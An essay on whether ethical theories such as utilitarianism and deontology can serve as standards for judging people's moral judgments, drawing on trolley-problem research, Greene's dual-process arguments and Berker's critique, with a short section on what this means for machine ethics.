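# Ethical Theory, Human Moral Judgment and Machine Ethics: Can Normative Theories Serve as Standards?

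## Two uses of ethical theory in the study of moral judgment

Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people judge actions to be right or wrong. Ethics asks which actions really are right or wrong. Psychologists have long borrowed theories and test cases from philosophers. They might use a theory as a standard for deciding whether people's judgments are correct, or only as a source of concepts for describing how people judge. The choice also matters to engineers who want machines to behave ethically, because they have to decide how far to trust the human judgments they might copy.

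### The trolley and the footbridge

Much of the research starts from a pair of imaginary cases. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original case, about the driver of a runaway trolley, and Thomson (1985) reworked it in *The Trolley Problem*. In her version, the driver has fainted and five workmen stand on the track ahead. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In her footbridge case, you stand above the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley and save the five is to shove him into its path, which will kill him. Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas because harming one person would save several others. Thomson thought it was permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, but everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong.

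Larger samples are less unanimous. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one man at the switch and 51% would do so on the footbridge. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* compared groups of online survey workers, and its average scores seem to imply that about 78% of a vetted group refused to push, against 57% of an open one. The majority can be slim even at the switch, where only 50.7% of 1,135 respondents in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* called the sacrifice right. So most people refuse to push in some samples but not in others. The difference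 between the two cases is more consistent, and Awad and colleagues found it in every country they looked at.

If most people in a sample refuse to push one man to his death to save five, a psychologist can report that most people judge the push to be wrong. From the same data, the psychologist can also report that most people fail to choose the better outcome when it requires a push. The second report evaluates people's judgments as well as describing them, because it counts the refusal as a failure.

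A single word can turn a description of moral judgments into an evaluation of them. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, reports that small changes to the trolley story often lead participants to reject the utilitarian answer, and it calls these rejections "biases". The word may mean only departures from a baseline here, but it ordinarily implies a fault. A research abstract quoted in a LessWrong forum discussion, *explanations of deontological responses to moral dilemmas*, is more explicit. It argues that such refusals resemble known reasoning errors and so probably come from "some sort of error, or poor thinking". One commenter objected that a person who follows fixed rules and accepts the bad outcome that follows isn't thinking poorly and just isn't a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results.

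### What the theories imply

The commenter's objection depends on a distinction between normative and descriptive theories. A normative ethical theory is a theory of what makes actions right or wrong. A descriptive account is a theory of how people make moral judgments, whether or not those judgments are correct. A normative theory could be true even if nobody judged in accordance with it, but a descriptive account that fits nobody's judgments is false.

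Utilitarianism is the normative theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. On this view, it is right to push in the footbridge case for the same reason that it is right to throw the switch, because five lives count for more than one. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, call this version act utilitarianism and distinguish it from rule utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it follows from the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. A rule utilitarian could well refuse to push, reasoning that people are better off if strangers don't push each other off bridges. When psychologists call pushing the "utilitarian" answer, they mean the act version.

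Deontological theories hold that duties and rights can make an act wrong even when it has the best consequences. They usually imply that pushing the man is wrong. One reason is Immanuel Kant's principle that one should never treat a person merely as a means, since the plan works only by using the man's body as a brake. On a strict version of deontology, the number of people on the track makes no difference.

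Moderate deontology relaxes this by giving duties weights, so that other duties or large enough consequences can override them. A moderate deontologist would refuse to push someone to save five people but might do so to save a whole city.

Thomson's own solution shows how someone who gives weight to rights can treat the two cases differently. She holds that a right outweighs a mere gain in total welfare, so a net saving of four lives does not by itself justify killing anyone. On her view, turning the trolley is permissible partly because it already threatens people and will kill whatever the bystander does, so turning it only makes it threaten fewer people. Turning it also does not in itself wrong anyone, since it would not have wronged the man on the side track if the trolley had somehow missed him. She considers shoving a man off a bridge impermissible because that does wrong him, even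 if he lands unhurt.

Thomson admits that she is unsure why there should be a special permission to redirect threats. Her main evidence for the permission is that it allows the acts that seem clearly permissible and rules out the ones that seem clearly wrong. She also treats it as "a datum" that shoving someone infringes a right, which a theory of rights should explain but need not prove. Philosophers commonly work this way, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to grade ordinary judgments against the resulting theories. If a philosopher has partly fitted a theory to common verdicts, those verdicts will tend to pass when a psychologist scores them against it. A theory like utilitarianism, which conflicts with many common verdicts, avoids this circularity but needs other support.

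Psychologists also cannot look up an agreed expert answer, because philosophers disagree about these cases. In PhilPeople's *Footbridge*, the results page for one question in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 56% of 1,740 respondents accepted or leaned towards not pushing and 22% towards pushing. Most of the rest were undecided, found the question unclear or thought there was no fact of the matter. The philosophers were closer to agreement on the switch case, where PhilPeople reports about 66% for switching and 12% against.

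### Standard and vocabulary

In *Deontological Coherence*, the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell (2016) distinguish two ways researchers use ethical theories. In the standard use, researchers treat a theory as the standard of correctness and score people's moral judgments against it. In the vocabulary use, they take only hypotheses and concepts from the theory, such as the concepts of "duty", "right" or "greater good", and use them to describe how people judge. Holyoak and Powell think only the vocabulary use is defensible until someone has rationally established one of the theories. They call this policy methodological agnosticism.

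How many of the 42-country answers count as mistakes depends on the theory used to score them. Under utilitarianism, 49% of people in the average country got the footbridge wrong and 19% got the switch wrong. Under strict deontology, the 51% willing to push made the mistake. Thomson's view is harder to apply. She holds that turning the trolley is permissible but not required, so neither answer at the switch need be an error. But Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the story should do and offered two pictures to choose from, with no way to answer that either would be all right. Anyone scoring the replies therefore has to choose a theory and decide what a click on a picture means in that theory's terms.

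A researcher who uses a theory as a standard and has counted the errors will want to know what caused them, and perhaps how to correct them. Using a theory as a vocabulary leads to different questions. Awad and colleagues point to two differences between the cases. On the footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and killing him takes personal force. A psychologist can ask which difference matters more to people, and by how much, without any view on which ought to matter. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* changed the stakes instead, replacing death with severe injury in otherwise identical stories, and this experiment doesn't require a standard of correct judgment either.

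Labels borrowed from philosophy can serve this descriptive purpose if researchers use them with care. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains the convention that an answer is "characteristically utilitarian" if it maximises well-being for the larger number and "characteristically deontological" if it conforms to a relevant moral norm, such as the norm against killing. The label describes only the answer, and leaves open whether the person who gave it believes in utilitarianism or has reasoned about total well-being at all. Someone who cares little about the man on the bridge may also give the utilitarian answer. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is primarily a causal hypothesis stated in these terms. It holds that fast emotional responses drive deontological judgments and slower reasoning drives utilitarian ones. Using the theory as a standard requires the further claim that the slower answers are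 right.

Thomson's loop case, a third trolley case, shows the difference especially clearly. The side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them from the other side if the one man's heavy body did not stop it. The bystander therefore needs the man in order to save the five, much as the person on the footbridge does. Thomson concluded that turning the trolley is still permissible, because an extra stretch of track cannot make a major moral difference. Awad and colleagues found that 72% of respondents would turn the trolley in this case, nine points fewer than at the ordinary switch. On Thomson's view, people who change their answer because of the loop are responding to something that hardly matters, whereas someone who thinks the wrong lies in using a person as a means would say they have noticed the only thing that matters. More data could show why people changed their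 answers, but not whether they were right to do so.

### From "is" to "ought"

That limit is an instance of a general problem, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. In the eighteenth century, Hume observed that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Suppose someone argues that one ought not to push the man because nearly everyone judges that pushing him is wrong. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, because nearly everyone could be mistaken. The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that whatever nearly everyone judges to be wrong is wrong, but that premise is itself a moral claim, which a survey cannot establish.

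Psychological findings can still bear on which moral judgments to trust when combined with a premise of this kind, and some such premises are much easier to accept than a whole ethical theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. They preferred the certain programme three to one. Another group read the same options in terms of how many would die, and their preferences were almost exactly reversed. A psychologist can say that something has gone wrong here without being a utilitarian or a deontologist. The only normative premise needed is that a change of wording alone should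 not change the answer, which hardly anyone disputes. But the experiment does not show which answer is right.

Some philosophers extend the point and argue that psychology can expose unreliable moral judgments in general, much as a test can expose a faulty scientific instrument. This broader claim is harder to support, because we must know which features are irrelevant before we can call a judgment unreliable for responding to one. It is easy to see that wording is irrelevant, but ethical theories disagree about whether Thomson's loop of track is, or the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch.

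People often infer an "ought" from an "is", and psychologists study how they do it. People who hear that a medicine will stop someone's pain readily conclude that the person ought to take it, and they withdraw the conclusion when they learn that the medicine causes seizures. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, found that changes to a story which weakened these inferences also weakened utilitarian judgments but had little effect on deontological ones. A researcher can report this without taking a position on whether the inferences are justified. Elqayam and Over (2016), in *From Is to Ought*, compare this approach to the study of reasoning with linguistics, where researchers record the grammar that speakers follow without judging whether it is correct. They add that research on reasoning at least has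 familiar candidates for a standard, such as logic and probability theory, while the standing of moral guidelines is far more controversial.

### Why machine ethics needs an answer

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that make ethically acceptable decisions. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, attribute the interest in it to the spread of machines into work such as driving, credit assessment, medicine and soldiering. Researchers in the field want to prevent harm, but some also expect that building an ethical theory into a machine will teach them something about the theory, and some think that robots might one day behave more ethically than people do. That last idea makes sense only if ethical behaviour can be measured by something other than agreement with people.

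A builder who wants a machine to judge well has to decide what role human judgments should play. If they are the target itself, a machine succeeds when it agrees with people. The builder then has to say which people, because judgments vary. Awad and colleagues found Americans much more willing to sacrifice one person to save others than Chinese or Japanese participants, and in the footbridge case the average country splits almost evenly. A builder might instead treat the judgments as evidence about the target, to be weighed and sometimes thrown out. This seems more natural for anyone who thinks that people can be wrong about morality, but it requires some way of telling good judgments from bad ones, and Hume's gap means that the judgments alone will not provide it. Or the builder might be confident enough in a theory to regard conflicting human judgments as a source of error and keep them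 out of the machine. A convinced act utilitarian would then build a machine that pushes the man off the bridge, against the view of most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey.

A psychologist can put off this decision indefinitely and still do good research, but someone building a machine probably cannot. Some writers propose that a machine should not act on its own when people have no consensus on what is right, but as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a decision not to act also has a moral side. In the footbridge case, for example, a machine that does nothing behaves as a deontologist would recommend, even if its builder rejects deontology.

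## The case for judging people's moral judgments by a theory

A researcher who uses an ethical theory as a standard sides with the theory when most people disagree with it, and so needs a reason to trust the theory more than the people. Defenders of the practice often look for that reason in the psychology of personal choices, such as whether to take a gamble. Psychologists in that field have scored people's answers against a theory since the 1950s, and some of the mistakes they report are hard to deny.

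### The analogy with personal choice

They use expected utility theory. Someone who follows it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, gives an example of how people depart from it. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Suppose they instead enter a two-stage lottery, with a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. If they get through, they can have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. If they must choose in advance, they pick the $30. But 80% of 25% is 20%, so these are the same two gambles as before, and people have reversed their choice because one of them now looks like a sure thing.

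Economists at first treated expected utility theory as both a description of how people choose and a standard for how they should. When people were found to violate the theory, some critics concluded that it had failed as both. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that it could still be the right standard even if it described people's choices wrongly, and Baron wants to treat moral decisions in the same way. He adds a third kind of model, the prescriptive, which is practical advice that allows for human limitations. He sees little use in calling a departure from the standard a bias if nobody can correct it.

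A short version of the analogy would be that expected utility theory is the standard for personal choice, so utilitarianism is the standard for moral choice. Baron does defend utilitarianism elsewhere, but in this article he argues for something weaker. His standard is a simple consequentialism, on which you should choose whatever you yourself expect to do most for people's goals, all things considered. The argument goes roughly like this:

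1. We express standards for decisions in order to get people to follow them, so we should ask which standards we have reason to want people to follow.
2. In answering, we must set aside the moral standards we already hold, or we will assume what we are trying to show.
3. That leaves our goals, both selfish and altruistic, as our only reasons for endorsing a standard.
4. We will achieve our goals best if people decide by the expected consequences for those goals.
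5. So we have reason to endorse that standard, and to worry when people violate it.

Baron's main illustration is a girl who has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. Many people hesitate to vaccinate in such cases because they think it is worse to cause a death than to allow one. The girl wants to live, so she has good reason to want others to ignore that distinction and vaccinate her. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument, since each of us would want the same treatment in her place. He allows that the distinction can matter if it matters to the person affected, for example to a patient who wants doctors to withdraw treatment but does not want them to kill her.

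The vaccine case is persuasive partly because one girl faces both risks. In the footbridge case, the risks fall on different people, and the man on the bridge has no selfish reason to endorse a rule that lets strangers push him off. A defender could ask us to imagine that none of the six people knows which one he will be. Each then has a five in six chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one in six chance if somebody does, so all six would want the push. But someone who thinks the man has a right not to be killed need not accept that a choice made without knowing who he is can take that right away. Expected utility theory compares gains and losses within one person's life. Utilitarianism adds them up across different lives in the same way, which requires a further justification that the analogy does not provide.

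The second step is also less neutral than it looks, because it removes convictions about rights and duties but keeps goals, which favors a standard built around goals. A deontologist would probably object even earlier, by denying that moral standards exist to help us get what we want. Baron, in turn, fairly complains that philosophers who defend the distinction between acts and omissions usually appeal to intuitions about cases, when those intuitions are what is in dispute. Each side can accuse the other of begging the question, and neither has a neutral way to settle the disagreement.

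Baron also thinks that the supposed errors arise because people learn moral rules without the reasons behind them. Children who learn in this way that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height often apply the formula to other shapes that look similar. In the moral case, a parent tells a child not to hurt people after he has hit his little brother, and the child grows up to apply the rule to vaccination laws and fuel taxes, where a small harm to some prevents a much larger harm to others. In one of Baron's studies, 39% of participants said they would vote for a 100% tax on petrol. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. When asked why they would still oppose it, 85% of that 48% said that the tax was unfair and 75% said that it would hurt some people.

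These voters knowingly reject what they take to be the better outcome, and Baron counts that as a mistake, but they may think fairness is worth some loss. The comparison with geometry doesn't help, because a teacher can measure the shape to show a pupil that an answer is wrong, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether fairness outweighs a benefit.

Baron is more convincing when he explains why researchers who want to talk about moral errors need a theory at all. Looking for inconsistencies isn't enough. Many people treat harmful acts and harmful omissions differently even when they see the two cases side by side, and they can give reasons for it, so they aren't inconsistent by their own standards. A psychologist who calls them biased is relying on a view about which differences matter, and Baron says psychologists should state that view openly.

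### Moral rules of thumb

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to rely on much less theory. He started from Kahneman and Tversky's work on heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to answer hard questions quickly. People asked how many words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing" give a higher number than people asked how many have "n" as the second-to-last letter. This must be wrong, since every word that ends in "-ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. People go by how easily examples come to mind, which usually works but fails here. Sunstein argued that moral rules such as "do not lie" are often heuristics too, and that people go wrong when they apply them to cases where the reason for the rule is missing.

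Sunstein saw that there is no moral equivalent of counting the letters. A utilitarian can say that the ban on lying is a heuristic for promoting well-being, but a deontologist can reply that promoting well-being is itself a heuristic, which usually leads to right actions but sometimes to terrible ones. So Sunstein used neither theory as his benchmark and looked instead for errors that people with very different theories could recognise. For some of his examples he also assumed what he called weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of laws matter, other things being equal. A weak consequentialist can also care about rights and count violations of them as bad consequences.

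One of Sunstein's examples comes from a study of car safety by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which was almost twice as dangerous. When other participants saw only the totals, 2% and 1.01%, they chose the lower risk. Sunstein attributes the choice of the first car to the rule "punish betrayals of trust", which makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for air bags.

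Even someone who isn't a utilitarian can think that something has gone wrong here, as long as they assume that car buyers want to live. Koehler and Gershoff were not persuaded, because an air bag that kills someone also damages trust and makes people feel less safe, and it may be reasonable to accept some extra risk to avoid that. Sunstein answered that these effects occur only because people are so averse to betrayal, so they cannot justify the aversion. His answer is good but incomplete, since a groundless fear is still unpleasant for the person who has it. The bigger problem is that choosing a car for yourself is hardly a moral judgment. Sunstein conceded that the preference might be a matter of taste, and predicted that people would choose the same way for friends and family.

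His other main examples are clearly moral but more disputable. In an experiment that Baron describes, participants set penalties for a company whose vaccine or birth-control pill had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would push companies to make safer products. In another, it would lead the company to stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both versions. Sunstein thought they were matching the penalty to their outrage and ignoring its effects.

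Someone who believes that punishment should fit the offence will see nothing wrong with that. Even a consequentialist might defend the participants. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson pointed out that people expect courts to decide what a defendant deserves and legislatures to deal with wider effects, and this division of labour may work better than asking every jury to predict the future of the vaccine market.

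Another legal scholar, Matthew Adler, found an ambiguity in weak consequentialism that affects most of Sunstein's examples. It could mean only that consequences count for something, even if duties always outrank them. Nearly everyone accepts that, but it does not make the judges' penalties a mistake. It could also mean that consequences override duties in many ordinary cases. The penalties then do look mistaken, but plenty of deontologists would reject that premise. Sunstein replied that Adler might be right, and that some of his own examples fail unless consequences have real weight. He still expected most people to agree on reflection that their intuitions had misfired, and researchers could test that prediction.

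Baron criticised Sunstein from the other direction. He saw no reason to give up an ambitious theory just because many people reject it, since they might be wrong or might not have considered the best arguments for it. He also suggested proceeding without agreement by making the standard conditional: if you care about good consequences, these habits of thought will lead you away from them. A deontologist can accept a finding in that form, but it shows that someone has judged wrongly only if that person cares about consequences above the other things at stake.

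### Arguments from the origins of intuitions

Sunstein suggested that the footbridge and switch cases may not differ in principle, and may seem different only because people follow a heuristic against throwing others to their deaths. He did not engage with Thomson's arguments. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have tried to support a similar conclusion with evidence about where the intuitions come from.

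Singer's interest in the question comes from a long dispute over counterexamples. Critics of utilitarianism often describe an act that the theory would require, such as framing an innocent man to stop a lynch mob from killing several others. They say everyone can see the act is wrong, and conclude that the theory is false. Singer objects that a normative theory does not have to explain moral intuitions the way a theory in physics has to explain measurements. It could reject all of them and still be better than its rivals. If an intuition comes from an unreliable source, it is a poor reason to give up a theory.

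Selim Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) examines several versions of this argument. The crudest is that deontological intuitions come from emotion and utilitarian ones from reasoning, so we should trust only the second kind. This requires some reason to think that emotions are bad guides to morality, and many philosophers have held that they are good ones. Another version calls the emotional responses heuristics, but nobody can show that a heuristic gives wrong answers without knowing the right ones. A third relies on the fact that our ancestors evolved in small groups where all violence happened at close range. Berker replies that evolution also shaped the abilities we use in utilitarian reasoning, mathematics and science.

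He thinks that Greene and Singer's best argument is this one:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is "personal", meaning roughly that someone inflicts it directly and at close range.
2. Whether a harm is personal in this sense is morally irrelevant.
3. So the processing behind deontological intuitions responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no real weight.

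Greene cited brain scans and response times as evidence about this processing, but Berker points out that the response times did not bear out Greene's prediction. He also doubts the first premise. Deontologists also object to lying and promise-breaking, which need not involve physical harm. And people sometimes accept personal harms. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will then hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although the harm counts as personal by Greene's original criteria. Greene has since admitted that those criteria do not work.

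The second premise will need another look if researchers find a better description of what people respond to. It is easy to agree that physical closeness doesn't matter in itself, but the real difference between the footbridge and the switch may be that one uses a person as a means, which is much harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Berker adds that the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. A deontologist can bring the same charge against utilitarian intuitions, for example that they ignore the difference between a loss someone accepts for his own later benefit and a loss others impose on him for their benefit.

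Berker's most important objection concerns the source of the second premise. No experiment can show that a feature is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer have to judge that for themselves, and both acknowledge this. Berker argues that their conclusion then depends entirely on this judgment. The argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional", so it makes no difference which parts of the brain are active.

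Berker seems right about the brain scans, but simpler experiments can still be useful. People often do not know what drives their own judgments. Someone might sincerely say that she refuses to push the man because of his rights, and then discover that she would drop him through a trap door. She would still have to judge whether the difference between pushing and dropping matters, but she could not have learned by reflection alone that she was responding to it.

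### Greene's reply

Greene has defended and revised his argument several times. Königs (2018) notes that Greene has worked hard to show that his findings matter for ethics, but doubts whether his case for utilitarianism needs the neuroscience. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional reactions, which evolution, culture and personal experience have tuned to familiar situations. He argues that we should rely on these reactions less when a problem is unfamiliar, because it would take something like a miracle for them to get it right.

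Greene returns to both lines of argument in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, a more recent essay with the psychologist Lucius Caviola. They describe a study in which 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, but 59% approved of dropping him through a trap door by hitting a switch. In both versions the man dies and his body stops the trolley. Only the push involves what Greene calls personal force. Caviola and Greene ask us to imagine a friend who phones from the footbridge for advice, and say we would not ask whether she has to use her hands or can use a switch. They concede that treating this difference as irrelevant is a value judgment, but say that it is common sense and that people can accept it without being utilitarians.

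This is a better answer to Berker than the original argument, because the moral premise is modest and we learn something new from the experiment. But Berker had already objected that participants in Greene's research on personal force were less likely to approve if they doubted that the plan would save the five, so they may have been judging different situations. Caviola and Greene report, however, that a later study in 45 countries also found an effect of personal force.

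Even if we accept the finding and the value judgment, it is unclear which answers to correct. Someone who agrees that it should make no difference whether a person kills with their hands or with a switch could decide that both killings are permissible, or that both are wrong. About four in ten participants did not approve of even the trap door, and personal force can't explain their answer, since opening a trap door takes none. They may have objected to using the man to stop the trolley, and many non-utilitarians think this matters.

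The argument from unfamiliar cases is meant to cover these people too. Caviola and Greene say that we learn to feel bad about violence because it nearly always has bad results, and that we still feel bad about it in a sacrificial dilemma, where it has the better result. This is a plausible account of how the aversion arises. But it shows that the aversion is mistaken only if the aversion is supposed to predict results, and a deontologist would say that pushing an innocent man to his death is wrong for other reasons. Berker's point about heuristics applies here too, because we need to know what makes an act wrong before we can say that the feeling is mistaken.

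### Departures from utilitarianism

Much of Caviola and Greene's essay surveys how people differ from utilitarians. People are partial, and feel more obliged to save a child drowning in front of them than one dying in a distant country. They do not try to do the most good, and often give to a charity they like when they know another would achieve more per dollar. They reject some harmful acts that would have better results overall. They also care about things besides total well-being, such as equality, or beauty and biodiversity for their own sake.

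Caviola and Greene call all of these "deviations", but some are much easier to criticise than others. Most donors do not know that the best charities can be many times more effective than ordinary ones. If a donor wants to help as many people as possible but picks an ineffective charity because she does not know this, she is making a mistake by her own standard. Some people also judge a population by its average happiness, so they would add more suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered slightly less than everyone else. That is hard to defend on most theories, and people rely less on averages when they think more carefully.

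A parent who puts her own child first departs from utilitarianism, but most people think that parents have special duties to their children, and she may have thought about the matter as carefully as anyone. Caviola and Greene suggest that such partiality may come from evolution rather than from a good moral reason. As Berker observed, though, evolution also influenced our other moral judgments.

Their discussion of Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a similar difficulty. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any pleasant experience you wanted. Most people say they would rather live a real life, which seems to show that they value something besides happiness. But when researchers asked people to suppose they were already in the machine and that life outside would be different or worse, most preferred to stay. Caviola and Greene take this as a sign that a preference for the status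 quo has made Nozick's argument look stronger than it is. They may be right, but people who expect a worse life outside have an ordinary reason to stay.

Their conclusion is more cautious than the one Berker attributed to Greene in 2009. They say psychology cannot show that utilitarianism is correct but can weaken some of the intuitive arguments against it. To mark the refusal to push as an error, people who score moral judgments by utilitarianism need positive grounds for thinking that pushing is right, and a weak objection to a theory is not evidence that the theory is true.

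Caviola and Greene also distinguish utilitarian theory from how a sensible utilitarian would live. Real situations are uncertain, and people are bad at judging when a killing would save lives. Caviola and Greene therefore recommend that utilitarians adopt rules and virtues that work well in practice, and they regard constraints on harming people as essential guardrails. By that advice, a firm habit of never pushing strangers off bridges is good, even if it leads to the wrong answer in a story where the outcome is certain. A psychologist who scores answers by act utilitarianism can say that someone with this habit got the story wrong, but would need further evidence to say that the person ought to change their moral habits.

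## The argument for agnosticism about ethical theory

Holyoak and Powell object to scoring people's moral judgments against an ethical theory. They argue that nobody has yet shown which theory is right, so a psychologist who uses one as the standard cannot know whether answers that depart from it are mistaken. They don't argue that utilitarianism is false, or that ordinary moral judgments are fine as they are.

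Agnostics about ethical theory say that someone has to establish a theory rationally before we use it to tell people that they are mistaken. Probability theory offers an example of how this can be done. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. By his own estimates, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he has spent £1.20 on tickets that will pay exactly £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. As long as the man dislikes losing money, he can see that something is wrong with his estimates without first accepting probability theory.

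Nobody has a comparable argument against a woman who refuses to push the man off the footbridge. She thinks that killing one person is worse than letting five die, and she acts accordingly, so by her own standards she loses nothing. Utilitarians such as Baron, Greene and Singer can argue with her, but they all rely at some point on a premise about what matters morally, and she can reject it. A deontologist who wants to show that the people who push are wrong also needs such a premise, and those people can reject it too.

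Holyoak and Powell think an ill-founded standard is worse than none. If the ethical theory used as the standard is wrong, the psychologist will look for a mental flaw behind right answers and won't think to ask what led other people to wrong ones. Someone might reply that a doubtful standard is still better than none, just as a clock that runs slightly fast is better than no clock. But we only know that a clock runs slightly fast because we have better clocks to compare it with.

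This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because researchers have learned a lot with the help of disputed standards. Elqayam and Evans's *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011) makes a broader case against such standards, but concedes that logic and decision theory inspired some of the most productive experiments on human thinking. A bad standard may do little harm if researchers also record people's actual answers, so that others can reinterpret the results.

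### Atheism and agnosticism as policies

Holyoak and Powell borrow their policy from the sociology of religion. In *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), Peter Berger pointed out that sociologists can study how religious beliefs arise and spread but have no method for finding out whether any god exists. He concluded that they should explain religion as a human product, and called this "methodological atheism". Berger was a Christian, and by "methodological" he meant that the atheism applied only to a sociologist's work.

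Holyoak and Powell call their own policy both "atheism" and "agnosticism", but the two words suggest different policies. Suppose a historian wants to know why so many people in Britain came to oppose the slave trade. She could cite sermons, pamphlets and economic interests. She could also say that people came to see that the trade was wrong. A methodological atheist rules out that last explanation and looks for a complete account without it. An agnostic assumes neither that it is true nor that it is false. The religion scholar Ninian Smart similarly objected that Berger's policy of atheism isn't neutral, and he recommended agnosticism instead.

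Agnosticism fits Holyoak and Powell's argument better. Their premise is that nobody has established an ethical theory, which doesn't imply that all the theories are false. An agnostic can't claim that those who refuse to push have made a mistake, or that moral beliefs are nothing but evolved feelings. Because the policy concerns theories of what makes acts right or wrong, a psychologist can follow it and remain quite sure that slavery is wrong.

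### Scoring a hundred answers

The number of moral judgments that count as errors can vary widely with the ethical theory used as the standard. Suppose 100 people have to choose between pushing the man off the footbridge and letting the five die, and 80 of them refuse to push. The 80 refusals are errors under act utilitarianism, whereas the 20 decisions to push are errors under absolute deontology, on which no number of lives can justify the push.

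Under moderate deontology, the number of errors depends on how many lives must be at stake to override the duty not to kill. If the threshold is 1,000, the push is wrong and there are again 20 errors. With a threshold of five, there are 80 errors if meeting it makes the push a duty, and none if meeting it only makes the push permissible, because either choice is then acceptable. Moderate deontologists don't agree on a threshold, so a researcher who wants to score by their theory has to choose one.

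Now suppose the same people face a second case, in which pushing the man would save a million lives. The 20 who pushed before push again, and 50 of the others join them. If the limit is 1,000 lives and pushing becomes a duty above it, the errors are as follows.

| Theory used as the standard | Errors when five lives are at stake | Errors when a million are at stake | Total out of 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
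| Act utilitarianism | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Absolute deontology | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Moderate deontology | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The people and their judgments are the same in every row, but a utilitarian could report that they get more than half of these cases wrong, while a moderate deontologist could report that they get three-quarters right.

### Why the data cannot choose the standard

The last row of the table shows that people do best by the standard of moderate deontology. This means only that the theory describes these people best, which is no evidence that its verdicts are correct.

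Elqayam and Evans's case centres on rejecting "normativism", the idea that human thinking reflects a normative system, such as logic or probability theory, and should be measured against it. They recommend descriptivism instead, on which psychologists describe and explain thinking without evaluating it. Their main worry is what they call the arbitration problem. When two normative systems give different answers, psychologists are tempted to use experiments to decide between them, which experiments can't do.

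Their best example is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that if there is an A on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other. By standard logic, you should turn over the A and the 7, because only a card with an A and no 3 can break the rule. About 10% of people do this. Keith Stanovich, who studies individual differences in reasoning, noticed that they tended to be more intelligent, and took this as a sign that logic was the right standard for the task. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater favored probability theory as the standard, because the majority's choices made sense as an efficient way of gathering information.

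Elqayam and Evans object that both sides infer an "ought" from an "is", and that they can't agree which "is" to start from. (Stanovich and his colleague Richard West later gave up this way of choosing a standard.) The same disagreement could easily arise over the footbridge. Refusing is right if we go by the majority of the 100 people, but if the 20 who push turn out to have higher test scores and we go by intelligence, pushing is right. Either conclusion requires a further premise, that the majority or the more intelligent are better judges of right and wrong, and people's answers don't support that premise.

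They also warn against a mistake in the opposite direction, which they call the "ought-is" fallacy. Evans, like Greene, distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slower reasoning. This distinction can easily lead people to assume that slow thinking produces correct answers and fast thinking produces errors, and then to treat every correct answer as evidence of slow thinking. But people can be right by luck or out of good habit, and they can reason carefully from a bad rule, as a gambler does when he works out that his number must be due.

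Suppose a researcher scores answers by utilitarianism, labels the 20 pushers as the careful thinkers, and then reports that careful thinkers favour the greater good. Her result is guaranteed, because she used people's answers to decide who had been careful. One of the 20 may have pushed on impulse, and one of the 80 may have spent an hour on Thomson's arguments about rights. To find out who had been careful, she would have to measure deliberation separately from the verdict, for example by timing people or asking them to think aloud.

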